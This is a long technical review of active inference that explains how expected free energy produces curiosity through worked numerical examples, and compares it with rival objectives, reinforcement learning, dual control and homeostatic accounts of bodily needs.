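| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0 |
| Expected free energy, by either form | 1.018 | 1.386 |

The cue scores better by 0.368 nats, which equals the information it provides. In the risk form, the cue's advantage comes from the variety of its readings. The animal has no preference among the four sights, so a policy that could produce either of two sights matches its preferences more closely than a policy that always produces the same sight. The ambiguity caused by the cue's unreliability reduces that advantage. A cue that was right only half the time would have an ambiguity of 0.693 nats and be no better than the wall.

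A second look gains less information. If each reading is right 90 percent of the time independently of the others, the second agrees with the first in 82 percent of cases and leaves the animal 98.8 percent sure. In the other 18 percent, the readings cancel out and return the animal to even odds. The average uncertainty after two looks is 0.179 nats, so the second look gains 0.146. A third look gains 0.021 nats on average if the first two readings agreed, but 0.368 if they conflicted, the same as the first look. The animal's curiosity therefore fades as it becomes more certain and returns when the readings conflict.

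### The scale of the preferences

Suppose the cue stands in a cold wind, and the sights there have a log preference 0.5 nats lower than the wall's. The information still adds 0.368 nats to the score for looking at the cue, so looking at the cue now scores 0.132 nats worse than looking at the wall. An animal that always takes the best-scoring policy therefore does not look at the cue. If the log preference had been only 0.25 nats lower, it would have looked, even though it is equally uncertain in both cases and would learn the same amount.

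How curiously an agent behaves depends on the scale of its preferences, because the answer to a two-answer question provides at most 0.693 nats of information, while differences in log preference have no upper limit. Exploring and exploiting have equal weight in the formula for expected free energy, and *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, a work on active inference in strategic games, calls them equally important aspects of minimizing it. But a designer who doubles every log preference halves the relative weight of information.

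Designers of reinforcement learning agents usually choose a separate number to weight curiosity against reward. Sajid, Ball and colleagues say in *Active inference: demystified and compared* that active inference has no such number, but that the precision of the agent's priors plays a similar role. In the example, the preferences play that role. Multiplying the utilities behind a preference distribution by ten makes the distribution much sharper and the agent much less curious.

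Weak preferences can also lead an agent to choose a policy that sometimes leaves it in a less preferred state. Sajid and her coauthors point out that matching a distribution differs from maximizing a reward in this way. Suppose an animal always knows whether it is fed, and gives "fed" a preference of 0.95 and "starving" 0.05. A policy that guarantees food has a risk of 0.05 nats, but one that leaves the animal starving one time in twenty matches its preferences exactly and has a risk of zero. Ambiguity is zero for both policies, so the animal slightly favors the one under which it sometimes starves. The information form favors the same policy because it counts 0.20 nats for finding out whether there was any food. A designer can reduce this effect by making the preferences more extreme, but cannot remove it.

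### Hidden states, model parameters and noise

So far the animal has been curious about a hidden state, the location of the food. It might also be unsure how reliable the cue is. That reliability is a parameter of its model, one of the numbers in the likelihood table. Many writers call expected information gain about states "salience" and expected information gain about parameters "novelty". The full expected free energy has a term for each.

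The two kinds of curiosity fade differently. If the food moves to a random side every night, the animal is uncertain where it is each morning, so looking becomes valuable again. A parameter stays the same, so novelty declines permanently as the agent gains experience.

A lever that turns on a light with an unknown probability shows how quickly an agent's expected information gain falls as it learns. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, one press is expected to give 0.193 nats of information about the parameter. After 18 presses and nine flashes, the next press is expected to give only 0.024. The light is still as unpredictable as before, with a surprise of 0.693 nats on every press, but the agent has little left to learn about it. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes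 novelty in general as the surprise the agent expects minus the part that no learning could remove.

This subtraction separates novelty from a simpler kind of artificial curiosity, which rewards an agent whenever its predictions fail. Such an agent would press the lever forever. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, because a screen full of static produces endless prediction errors. In one of Furutanpey and Dustdar's test worlds, a ten-by-ten grid, the agent has to catch randomly moving butterflies, but an agent driven by prediction error follows their unpredictable movements instead.

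Information gain about states does not offer this protection. If the model treats the light as a hidden state that is on or off, and the agent sees it clearly, each press resolves 0.693 nats of uncertainty and the agent keeps pressing indefinitely. If the model instead treats the flashes as random noise from a lever that never changes state, a press resolves no uncertainty. What the agent seeks out therefore depends on what its designer counted as a state. Furutanpey and Dustdar leave the state term out of their agent, noting that when the agent can see everything, the term equals the unpredictability of the next state and does not fall to zero. They also add a penalty for unpredictable transitions that is not in the standard formula.

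### Exploring at random

Agents can also explore without being curious. Most active inference agents choose policies at random, with probabilities proportional to e^−G, where G is a policy's expected free energy, so they sometimes take a policy that doesn't have the lowest G. When the wall and the cue were equally pleasant, the animal would look at the cue 59 percent of the time. With the cold wind, it would still look at the cue 47 percent of the time, even though that policy then has the higher G.

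A precision parameter, which multiplies the scores, controls this randomness. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, call it "inverse randomness". With a precision of 10, the animal looks at the cue 98 percent of the time without the wind and 21 percent with it. With a precision of zero, it looks half the time with or without the wind, and would do the same if the cue carried no information. Random exploration is useful when an agent cannot tell in advance which actions will be informative, but it wastes effort on questions the agent has already answered.

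Sajid and her coauthors compared the two approaches on a modified version of FrozenLake, a small grid-world exercise from a software collection for testing learning agents. One agent used active inference. Another used Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from reward, and explored by occasionally acting at random. A third, a Bayesian reinforcement learner, drew one model at random from those it still considered plausible and acted as if it were true. When the researchers removed the reward, the active inference agent kept seeking information to improve its model, but the Q-learner did not. The Bayesian learner, which keeps track of its uncertainty in another way, behaved much like the active inference agent, so information-seeking without reward is not unique to expected free energy.

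### The maze with a cue

The standard demonstration of epistemic value uses a T-shaped maze like the one in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, with a reward in one arm and a cue that shows which arm holds it. Friston and colleagues introduced the design in 2015. In *Generalised free energy and active inference*, Parr and Friston (2019) give the agent no preference for or against the cue or the starting point, so any reason it has to visit the cue must be epistemic.

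*Making the Environment an Informative Place* studies actions that make later choices easier. In one simulation, an agent that accounted for its uncertainty went to the cue first and then collected the reward on most trials. Agents that ignored their uncertainty went straight to an arm and missed the reward half the time, at least at first. When the reward stayed in the same place over many trials, the first agent stopped visiting the cue because it could already predict what the cue would show.

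*Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* applies the same idea to deliberation. Rats in such mazes often pause at the junction and look back and forth before choosing, mainly on the first few trials and again after the reward moves. The simulated rats treated deliberation as an action that gained information, and they stopped deliberating once they had resolved their uncertainty. Changing the model's parameters changed how soon they stopped but not the overall pattern.

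These results fit the theory, but visiting the cue is weak evidence of curiosity. If the cue is right 90 percent of the time, an agent that cared only about the reward would raise its chances from 50 to 90 percent by checking first, provided that it planned to act on what it learned. The epistemic term is needed in many of these models because a policy is a fixed sequence of actions, as in the synthesis by Da Costa and colleagues. The agent scores each sequence in advance, and "cue, then left" finds the reward as often as "left" does, so expected reward alone gives it no reason to visit the cue. An agent that looked at something of no use to it would be better evidence of curiosity.

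### Discovering a rule

*Active Inference, Curiosity and Insight* (Friston, Lin and colleagues, 2017) simulates one such agent to model sudden understanding. The agent has to solve a puzzle by discovering which rule makes an answer correct. It first gathers observations, then compares simpler versions of its model to see which explains them best. The paper links this comparison to sleep and to "aha" moments.

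Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, return to the puzzle with an agent that also chooses observations to distinguish between possible rules. This adds information gain about whole models to the terms for states and parameters. The agent faces three colored balls, can see only one at a time, and has to name a color. The correct answer is green if the center ball is green, the color of the left ball if it is red, and the color of the right ball if it is blue. An agent that already knew the rule looked at the center ball, found it red, looked at the left ball, and gave the correct answer. It then repeated the answer but also looked at the right ball. That ball's color could no longer affect its score, so only the epistemic term gave it a reason to look.

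In the main experiment, the agent did not know the rule and started with 81 candidate rules. It eliminated candidates by looking at balls and trying answers, and adopted a rule once the odds in favor of that rule passed e¹⁶, or nearly nine million to one. In most games this took between 9 and 40 trials, most commonly about 14. The researchers then removed parts of the information term and replayed the games with the same sequences of balls.

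| Information the agent seeks | Trials to find the rule | Average score (right answers minus wrong ones) |
|---|---|---|
| States, parameters and models | 19.4 on average | 150 |
| States only | 28.5 on average | 89.2 |
| None | No discovery within 64 trials in about half the games | 51 |

Without any information term, the agent had no reason to favor one action over another while searching, so its behavior was random. The last row therefore compares directed with random exploration, and random exploration does much worse. In one game that the researchers examined closely, seeking information about parameters was enough to eliminate most of the rules, while seeking information about models mattered later, when only a few plausible rules remained.

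The designers, however, arranged for curiosity to prevail by keeping the agent's preferences flat until it had found the rule. The finished agent had log preferences of 2 for a right answer, −6 for a wrong one and 0 for silence. Under these preferences, a blind guess among three colors is on average 3.33 nats worse than silence, while learning whether the answer is right can provide at most 0.693 nats of information. An agent with these preferences from the start would have had a strong reason never to guess. The paper also suggests switching off novelty-seeking after the discovery by multiplying the counts behind the chosen rule by a large number, such as 512, so that the agent treats the rule as settled.

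In one of the 64 games, the agent adopted a wrong rule after only six trials. One error in 64 is far more than would be expected at odds of nine million to one, so the agent must sometimes be overconfident. The task was also narrow, because the agent already knew how the game worked, except for what counted as correct, and the true rule was among its 81 candidates. Friston and colleagues took inspiration from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, but they say their method addresses only a small part of that challenge.

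### Robots that learn commands

Tinker and colleagues tested curiosity in an agent that had to learn its model of the world from scratch. Their simulated robot has two wheels, a jointed arm, 16 touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. It receives commands such as "push left blue dumbbell", built from six verbs, six colors and five objects. The researchers trained the robots on 60 of the 180 possible commands and tested them on the other 120. A robot earned a reward for carrying out its command. Whenever it achieved any goal, commanded or not, a tutor's voice named what it had done.

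The robot's version of expected free energy is the sum of information gain, reward, and a bonus for varied movements, which amount to random exploration. Robots in the "no curiosity" group kept the movement bonus and lost only the information term, so the experiment isolates the effect of seeking information. Ten robots in each group trained for 60,000 episodes.

Robots with full curiosity succeeded on 85.1 percent of the commands they had never trained on, compared with 41 percent for those without curiosity. A third group, curious about sights, touch and the position of the arm but not about the tutor's voice, fell in between. Curiosity about the voice gives a robot a reason to do things whose names it cannot yet predict, which may be why it helped with language. Halfway through training, the curious robots often moved objects around in a way that resembled play, without carrying out the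 command.

Curiosity mainly affected the speed of learning. Robots without curiosity reached 80.8 percent when trained for twice as long. Curiosity was also not enough by itself. Fully curious robots with only 48 possible commands, a third of them used in training, succeeded on 29 percent of the new ones. A more conventional reinforcement learner scored almost zero on the full set of verbs, but it also lacked the robots' predictive model, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of curiosity.

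The scale of the preferences matters here too, but the designers left the reward unchanged and scaled information gain instead. They multiplied it by 1 for touch and for the arm's position, by 0.3 for the tutor's voice and by 0.03 for vision. The formula for expected free energy gives every nat of information the same value, so these weights do not come from it. They also adapted an earlier robot design that rewarded information about the model's parameters. Their version rewards information about hidden states, so the robots formally seek salience rather than novelty.

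In "Active inference and artificial reasoning", Friston and colleagues argue that an agent can learn to infer but cannot learn to be curious. They reason that the value of an observation depends on what the agent already believes, so no fixed rule linking observations to actions can stay curious as those beliefs change. Tinker and colleagues nevertheless describe their robots as learning to be curious. Each robot measures how far its beliefs changed after each observation, treats the change as a reward, and learns which movements tend to produce more of it, rather than calculating the expected information gain of each possible action before it moves. The rule it learns keeps changing, because the robot trains again after every episode while its model improves. The argument therefore applies to an agent that has stopped learning, which might go on repeating actions that were once informative,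 but not to one that keeps updating its habits as its beliefs change.

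## Whether the curiosity term is derived or put in by definition

Proponents usually defend expected free energy, G, with an argument by elimination. If everything that persists minimizes free energy, an agent that chooses among policies must expect to choose those that keep its free energy low. It doesn't know what it will observe, so it has to use the free energy it expects. If that quantity is G, the agent's curiosity follows from the same principle as its perception, and no designer had to add it.

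The last step of the argument is weak. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) point out in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the argument requires a definition of free energy for observations that have not happened yet, and that G is only one candidate. The most direct definition they could find contains no reward for information.

### Extending free energy into the future

In variational free energy, q(s) is the agent's belief about the hidden state after an observation. The direct extension uses the belief the agent would hold after a future observation, and averages over everything it might observe. Millidge and his coauthors call this the free energy of the future:

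FEF(π) = average of [ln q(s|o,π) − ln p(o,s|C)]

Here p(o,s|C) is a model biased toward the agent's goals. It multiplies the preference for an observation, p(o|C), by the belief that would follow from that observation, q(s|o,π). In the same notation, expected free energy is:

G(π) = average of [ln q(s|π) − ln p(o,s|C)]

The only difference is that G starts from the agent's forecast before the observation, while the free energy of the future starts from its belief afterward. Subtracting one from the other leaves:

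FEF(π) − G(π) = average of [ln q(s|o,π) − ln q(s|π)]

The right-hand side is the expected information gain, so expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus that gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity term is "present by construction".

They also compare the two quantities as bounds. Variational free energy is never below surprise, and the free energy of the future is never below expected surprise, measured against the agent's preferences. With exact Bayesian updating, G equals expected surprise minus information gain, so it falls further below expected surprise the more the agent expects to learn. In the earlier example of an animal choosing between a cue and a blank wall, if the sights near the cue are 0.25 nats less preferred, looking at the cue raises expected surprise by 0.25 nats but lowers G by 0.118 nats. An agent that minimizes G therefore picks the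 more surprising option.

G can be higher than expected surprise if the agent updates its beliefs so poorly that its errors exceed the information gain. Millidge and his coauthors expect this mostly at the start of inference, before the agent has refined its beliefs.

They also tried another way to derive G from expected surprise. It produced the right expression but averaged over states and observations as if they were independent. To turn the result into G, they would have had to assume either that observations really are independent of states or that observations never change the agent's beliefs. Information gain is zero under either assumption, so the derivation would work only in cases without curiosity.

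### Indifferent or averse to information

Millidge and his coauthors go further and describe the free energy of the future as discouraging exploration. It splits into a misfit between observations and states plus a penalty equal to the information gain, much as variational free energy splits into accuracy and complexity. For the cue, that penalty is 0.368 nats, but the cue also lowers the misfit by the same amount, from 1.386 to 1.018. The total is therefore 1.386 for both the cue and the wall, and an agent with no preference among the sights is indifferent between the two.

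The agent does become averse to the cue if its preferences concern hidden states rather than what it sees. Suppose the hidden state consists of where the animal is looking and which side the food is on, and the animal prefers all four combinations equally, with a probability of 0.25 each. Its biased model then assigns the blank wall a probability of 0.5, because the wall looks the same wherever the food is, and assigns each reading of the cue 0.25. The free energy of the future is 0.693 nats for the wall and 1.386 for the cue, so the animal looks at the wall. This is the dark-room problem again, and it arises even though the animal doesn't prefer any state over another.

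The algebra shows that surprise minimization, extended in this way, does not reward learning for its own sake. G may still be a good objective. Millidge and his coauthors accept that it may work well as a heuristic, since exploration that sets an agent back now can benefit it later, and since G and expected surprise no longer differ once there is nothing left to learn. They note that designers of reinforcement learning agents give the same justification for adding curiosity bonuses.

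### The free energy of the expected future

Their own proposal keeps the information term but starts from a different idea, that an agent should make the future it predicts match the future it wants. They call this objective the free energy of the expected future:

FEEF(π) = KL[q(o,s|π) || p(o,s|C)]

It splits into a goal term minus the same expected information gain that appears in expected free energy (G). It also becomes variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so an agent could use one objective for both perceiving and planning. Expected free energy lacks that property, and Da Costa and colleagues present it as a second objective that complements variational free energy.

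The cue example shows a flaw in the proposal. If the agent updates exactly by Bayes' rule, the belief q(s|o,π) appears in both distributions and cancels, which leaves KL[q(o|π) || p(o|C)]. This is the risk term of expected free energy without the ambiguity term, so nothing penalizes noise. The table adds a second cue that points left or right at random. The animal again has no preference among the four sights.

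| Quantity, in nats | Cue right 90% of the time | Random cue | Blank wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |
| Free energy of the future | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Expected free energy | 1.018 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |

An agent that minimizes the free energy of the expected future values the random cue as much as the reliable one, because each cue gives two different readings equally often. In this example, its epistemic behavior would therefore differ from that of an agent that minimizes G, although Millidge and his coauthors expect the two to match. They do mention that their objective has an extra exploratory term that favors unpredictable observations.

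Expected free energy reduces to variational free energy in the present, but so does the free energy of the future, so this property doesn't single out expected free energy either. The two objectives are equivalent for observations the agent has already made, but they differ on whether it should look at the cue. Millidge and his coauthors leave open which objective, if any, the free energy principle requires. They also limit their result to discrete-time models and allow that a derivation might exist in continuous time, where the principle originated.

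### A derivation from physics

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) offers such a derivation, starting from the physics of a system interacting with its surroundings. According to the paper, random fluctuations dominate the motion of small particles, while people are large enough to follow classical mechanics, which makes them "precise agents". It argues that such agents are more likely to take courses of action with lower expected free energy.

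The core of the argument is short. Let a be a course of action and s the path that the outside world takes. By Bayes' rule:

−ln p(a) = average of [ln p(s|a) − ln p(s) − ln p(a|s)]

This is true of any system, whether or not it has goals. Now suppose that, once the outside path is given, the agent's actions and its sensations o each determine the other exactly. Then p(a|s) equals p(o|s), and substituting gives:

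−ln p(a) = average of [ln p(s|a) − ln p(s) − ln p(o|s)]

The first two parts form a risk term, with p(s) as the preferences, and the last part is ambiguity. The right-hand side is therefore an expected free energy, G, and it equals the negative log probability of the action. This avoids the objection about bounds, because G no longer has to bound anything.

The derivation doesn't predict curiosity, because it calculates the expected free energy of an action from how often the animal already does it. On this account, a spider that stays in its den on 95 percent of days has an expected free energy of 0.05 nats for staying in and 3.0 for going out, the negative logarithms of the two frequencies. If it went out on 95 percent of days, the values would be swapped. The formula contains an information term in both cases, and p(s), the "preference", is just the distribution of what usually happens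 around the spider. Being large enough to follow classical mechanics doesn't make something explore either, since a boulder is that large and doesn't explore.

The assumption about precision also changes what the terms mean. If actions and sensations determine each other once the outside path is given, ambiguity equals the uncertainty about what the agent will do in those surroundings. An agent whose surroundings fully determined its behavior would have no ambiguity. A cue that is right 90 percent of the time fits the scheme only if its errors count as events in the outside world, such as a loose pointer slipping.

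The derivation does explain why G has its particular form instead of the form of the free energy of the future, at least for systems that meet the condition. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* also specifies how to build an agent from two models, one of what each action would lead to and one of what the agent prefers. The two models must agree on how states produce observations. But a designer who builds an agent this way chooses the preferences first and lets G determine the behavior, whereas the derivation starts with the behavior and uses the preferences to describe it.

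### Epistemic priors

More recent work tries to recover G from variational free energy itself. The fullest account is by de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, who takes the method from a paper he wrote with colleagues in 2025 and another by Nuijten and colleagues in 2026. The agent plans by ordinary variational inference, but its model of the future has extra factors. One is a preference over future states. Two others, which de Vries calls epistemic priors, are:

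prior weight of a policy = exp(entropy of the states it may lead to)

prior weight of a state = exp(−entropy of the observations made in it)

A policy that leads to one certain state has a weight of 1, and one that leads to two equally likely states has a weight of 2. A state with certain observations has a weight of 1, and one with the cue's 0.325 nats of ambiguity has a weight of 0.72. When the agent minimizes variational free energy with these factors in its model, it chooses policies by expected free energy, along with a penalty for departing from its learned predictions and a habit term.

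De Vries concludes that choosing policies by G follows from standard inference under these modeling commitments and needs no new principle. The conclusion is mathematically right, but the reward for information comes entirely from the commitments. Free energy contains the negative logarithm of every factor in the model, so the second prior, exp(−entropy), adds the ambiguity term directly to the objective. The first prior supplies the entropy that turns a plain preference into a risk term. Without the two priors, the same inference gives an agent that pursues its preferences and stays close to its predictions, with no reward for information.

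These priors are also unusual because they depend on beliefs the agent is still working out. That may be a reasonable engineering choice, since it lets a planner run on the same message-passing software as perception. De Vries wants this for robots with limited time and power, although he doesn't compare the approach with other methods on any task.

Even with both priors, the agent may not look at the cue. De Vries defines preferences over states, as in the version of the example with four equally preferred combinations. The wall then has a risk of 0.693 nats and no ambiguity, while the cue has the same risk and an ambiguity of 0.325, so the agent looks at the wall. De Vries describes states with unambiguous observations as highly informative, but a blank wall is unambiguous and gives no information about where the food is.

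De Vries's second argument connects his priors to the physics. If an agent consists of many smaller agents, their random fluctuations average out, so the whole responds almost deterministically to what it senses. The remaining uncertainty is about the environment, and the agent can reduce it by acting. He calls exploration an emergent property of nesting agents in this way. Averaging does make large systems more predictable, and it may leave an agent uncertain only about its environment, but this doesn't imply that the agent will act to reduce that uncertainty. In his model, it does so because of the epistemic priors.

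### When every action is equally informative

Including the information term in the objective doesn't guarantee curious behavior. The clearest case is the linear-Gaussian model, which engineers have long used for tracking and control. In this model, the next state is a fixed multiple of the current state, plus the effect of the action and some bell-shaped noise. The sensor reads the state with bell-shaped noise of constant size. The Kalman filter is the standard way to estimate the state.

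For a single quantity, the expected information gain in this model is:

½ ln(1 + variance of the prediction / variance of the sensor noise)

The action doesn't appear in the formula for information gain. Pushing the system left or right moves the center of the agent's prediction but leaves its spread unchanged, so every policy yields the same amount of information, and the agent chooses between policies only by pursuing preferred outcomes. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved this for every planning horizon and concluded that agents of this type show no epistemic drive "under any circumstances" when they minimize the full expected free energy.

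They found an exception when an agent pursues information alone and its actions change the rule for how one state leads to the next, because such actions can alter the spread of its predictions. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) adds another exception, which comes from sensor noise and holds for the full objective. If the noise depends on the state, as when a camera works badly in the dark, the agent can move to a place where it sees better.

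Corva's smallest example has a predicted variance of 2 and two possible actions, staying at position 0 or moving to position 2. With a constant noise variance of 1, each action is worth 0.55 nats of information. If the noise variance is instead 1 plus the square of the position, it is 1 at position 0 and 5 at position 2. Staying is still worth 0.55 nats, but moving is worth only 0.17. The agent would give up as much as 0.38 nats of preference to stay at position 0, where its sensor is less noisy.

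Corva's agent calculates the noise only at the center of its prediction. This is an approximation, because the exact update is no longer a Kalman filter, but it is a common one in this literature. The mechanism is familiar from everyday life, since people walk closer to a sign to read it.

The objective includes the information term whatever the agent prefers, but the curious behavior disappears if a designer gives the agent a linear model with constant noise. By the standard of the first section, curiosity is therefore conditional, because it requires actions that differ in how much the agent would learn from them. It also depends on the designer's choice of objective, since using the free energy of the future instead would remove the information term.

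### Substitutes in deep-learning agents

To calculate expected information gain exactly, an agent must work out how every possible observation would change its beliefs. An agent that learns from images can't do this, so designers use a proxy. A common one is ensemble disagreement, in which several networks predict the next state and the planner treats the spread of their predictions as uncertainty.

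*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) examines such a proxy in a simulated car. The car's world model compresses camera images into an internal state, and its planner simulates 12 to 15 steps ahead. The planner rewards disagreement among five predictors with a weight of 0.1 and matching expert driving with a weight of 1. When the researchers supplied the obstacles' coordinates and added an obstacle penalty with a weight of 40, the car avoided all 28 obstacles. When they removed the coordinates and everything that depended on them, the car hit every obstacle in the comparison.

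To find out why, they trained a small classifier to detect obstacles from the internal state. They scored it by how often it rated a random scene with an obstacle above a random scene without one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.85 on states based on real images but only 0.71 after 15 imagined steps, so the world model was losing information about the obstacles as it predicted further ahead. Disagreement among the five predictors scored 0.52 on the same test. All five lost the obstacle in the same way, so their predictions agreed and the planner detected no uncertainty.

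Kwon and his coauthors trained only one world model, and some of the decline may have occurred because they trained the classifier on states from real images. The study also tested whether disagreement reveals missing information, not whether it makes an agent explore. Even so, an agent can't seek information that its proxy doesn't register as missing.

An older study, *Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, Grześ and colleagues, 2023), describes a proxy that seems to have worked against exploration. The study tested a series of agents, using five definitions of expected free energy, on a task that involves moving simple shapes around an image. Only the agents that maximized reward solved the task. One agent that minimized expected free energy chose "down" almost every time. It became very good at predicting the result of that action and gathered too little data about the others.

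The same agent without the epistemic term kept moving left and right and succeeded. Champion and his coauthors explain that their epistemic term made the agent's predicted state match the state it inferred from the next image as closely as possible. The term therefore has the opposite sign to the information gain in G, which grows as the two states move apart. It resembles the penalty in the free energy of the future. The failure is therefore evidence about that implementation more than about curiosity. Tinker and colleagues' robots, which earned a reward for large changes of belief, did explore. But Champion and colleagues called the right form of the epistemic term an open question, and a designer who has to choose the term's form, and even its sign, has not derived it from a principle.

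### Other ways to get exploration

An agent can also seek information without any epistemic term, because information helps it get what it wants. Suppose the animal values being fed 2.94 nats more than starving. If it can act on what it sees, one look at the cue is worth 1.18 nats because it improves the animal's chance of finding food.

A second look by itself is worth nothing to an agent that cares only about food. If the second reading agrees with the first, the animal goes where it was already going, and if the two conflict, it is back to even odds, so its overall chance of finding food remains 90 percent. Looking again, and then a third time if the readings conflict, raises the chance to 97.2 percent and is worth 0.21 nats. If each look carries a penalty of 0.1 nats, the average penalty for this plan is 0.118 nats. A reward maximizer that considers the whole plan will therefore follow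 it, while one that considers only the next look will stop after the first.

An agent with an epistemic term behaves like the better planner here without planning as far ahead. The 0.146 nats of information from a second look exceed the penalty for looking, and a third look is worthwhile only if the first two readings conflict. This usefulness is perhaps the best argument for the term. Millidge and his coauthors similarly suspect that deriving optimal exploration from reward would require an agent to plan over several connected steps and account for what it would learn along the way.

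Control engineers studied that problem decades ago under the name of dual control, as Corva recounts. Feldbaum observed that a controller working under uncertainty has to both steer a system and probe it to steer better later. The optimal controller does both to minimize a single cost, with no separate reward for information, but computing it is usually impractical. Bar-Shalom and Tse later argued that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, a controller can skip probing and treat its best estimate as the truth if and only if its actions don't affect the accuracy of its future estimates. Derpich and Yüksel have since found a counterexample to one direction of the claim. Corva argues that the linear-Gaussian result in active inference is a rediscovery of Bar-Shalom and Tse's result.

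The two sources of curiosity lead to different behavior when information is useless for gaining reward. If the cue showed the color of a distant rock, the reward maximizer would never give up reward to look at it, while the agent with an epistemic term would give up as much as that term says the information is worth. Statisticians accept this consequence in Bayesian experimental design, where they choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain because their purpose is to learn. The epistemic term in G is the same quantity, so an active inference agent with no preferences among outcomes is in effect choosing experiments by the same rule.

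A third approach is to make behavior or its outcomes as varied as possible. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) treats intrinsic motivation in general as maximizing entropy within constraints. The risk term in expected free energy already works like this when preferences are flat. But variety is not the same as information, so an agent that maximized the entropy of what it saw would watch the random cue as readily as the reliable one.

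## How bodily needs and learned habits become preferences

An agent eats because of the pragmatic part of expected free energy, which rewards outcomes the agent prefers. Without it, the agent would seek only information and would explore until it starved. In active inference, hunger and thirst are preferences about signals from inside the body, and natural selection or a designer usually fixes them in advance. Some researchers have instead let agents learn their preferences from experience, but these agents have not always learned preferences that would keep them alive.

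### Keeping a bodily variable near its target

An animal infers the state of its surroundings from sights and sounds. It can't measure its temperature or blood sugar directly either, so it has to infer the state of its body from interoceptive signals, such as a rumbling stomach or a feeling of cold. Anil Seth called this interoceptive inference in 2013. The animal's generative model therefore includes hidden states of the body, and some of its prior preferences are about the signals those states produce.

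A set point, the value a body tends to return to, becomes the center of a preference distribution. Suppose an animal's preferences for body temperature form a bell curve around 37°C with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. Leaving out a constant, the surprise of a temperature x is:

(x − 37)² / (2 × 0.5²)

A temperature of 36°C is then 2 nats more surprising than 37°C, and 35°C is 8 nats more surprising. If the standard deviation were 2°C, the same temperatures would add only 0.125 and 0.5 nats. The center of the curve determines the temperature the animal aims for. The curve's precision, 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation, determines how much the animal will give up to reach that temperature. An animal with the narrower curve would leave a meal to get out of the cold, while one with the wider curve might finish eating first.

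As long as the preference does not change with experience, the animal can remove the mismatch only by changing its temperature. Policies such as shivering or moving into the sun have lower expected free energy because they are predicted to bring its temperature closer to 37°C. A preference's narrowness is separate from its permanence, so a designer can write a narrow preference that the agent may later revise or a broad one that it can never revise.

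### Acting before the need arises

This kind of correction is homeostasis, in which negative feedback returns a variable to its set point after it drifts. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (Khan and Lowe, 2024) contrasts it with allostasis, in which the body predicts what it will need and adjusts its behavior, or the set points themselves, in advance. Acting in advance matters when the remedy is far away, because waiting for a deficit can then be fatal.

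An active inference agent that plans several steps ahead can behave allostatically without changing its set point. Suppose an animal is about to cross six steps of desert. Its water level is at its set point of 8 and falls by 1 with each step. Its preference has a standard deviation of 2, so a level of x has a surprise of (x − 8)²/8, again leaving out a constant. Drinking at the last pool would raise the level to 11 and immediately add 1.1 nats of surprise, so an animal that considered only the present would not drink.

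If the animal doesn't drink, its level falls to 2 by the end of the crossing, and the surprise adds up to 11.4 nats. If it drinks first, the level ends at 5, and the total is 3.5 nats, including the 1.1 at the pool. An animal that plans three steps ahead is indifferent between the two, and one that plans four or more steps ahead drinks. The same preference can therefore lead an animal to drink or not, depending on how far ahead it plans and whether its model correctly predicts the desert.

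Khan and Lowe tested the other form of allostasis, in which the set point moves. Their simulated agent has two internal variables, Energy and Socialness. Each ranges from 0 to 1, has an initial set point of 0.7 and falls by 0.03 per step. The agent observes a "tummy rumble" when Energy is below its set point and "loneliness" when Socialness is. It prefers not to observe either, but it dies only if Energy runs out. Food and a friend each appear with a probability of 20 percent per step. Eating raises Energy by 0.4 if food is present, and playing raises Socialness by 0.4 if a friend is present. Exploring guarantees that both food and a friend will be present on the next step.

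A simulated stress hormone, called cortisol, rises when observations become more surprising and when the agent has no clearly best action. The researchers ran four versions of the agent ten times each, for up to 300 steps. The basic version survived for 41 percent of a run on average. One meal replaces about 13 steps of lost Energy, but this agent chose to play 87 percent of the time and never explored. A version that also learned how its actions changed its motivational state survived for 68 percent of a run. A version that did not learn but let cortisol move its Energy set point survived for 89 percent. The version in which cortisol affected both the set point and learning speed survived for 96 percent.

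The average set point in the third version was 0.81, so that agent began to feel hungry earlier. Khan and Lowe did not test an agent with a fixed set point of 0.81, which might have done equally well. They describe the set point as rising with cortisol, but their printed formula divides the old set point by 1 plus the rise in cortisol, which would lower it. Cortisol responds partly to errors that have already occurred, so it is a less clear case of anticipation than the animal drinking before the desert. Khan and Lowe added the rule linking surprise to the set point rather than deriving it from free energy minimization.

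### Bodily needs as rewards

Reinforcement learning has its own account of bodily needs, homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out in 2014. According to *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026), it defines reward as a reduction in physiological deficit. Food rewards a hungry animal because it moves the body toward its set point, so the same food doesn't reward a full animal.

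The two accounts are closer than their vocabulary suggests. Let D₀ be the deficit now and D₁, D₂ and so on the deficits after each later step. The reward for a step is the old deficit minus the new one. If the agent multiplies each later reward by a further factor of γ, a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less, its total reward is:

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it maximizes its reward by minimizing the discounted sum of its future deficits. If the deficit is the surprise of a bodily state under the agent's preferences, an active inference agent that considered only pragmatic value and discounted the future in the same way would rank its options identically. Both kinds of agent can also plan ahead. Without discounting, a homeostatic reinforcement learner would lose 1.1 units of reward over the desert crossing if it drank first and 4.5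 if it didn't, so it would drink first too.

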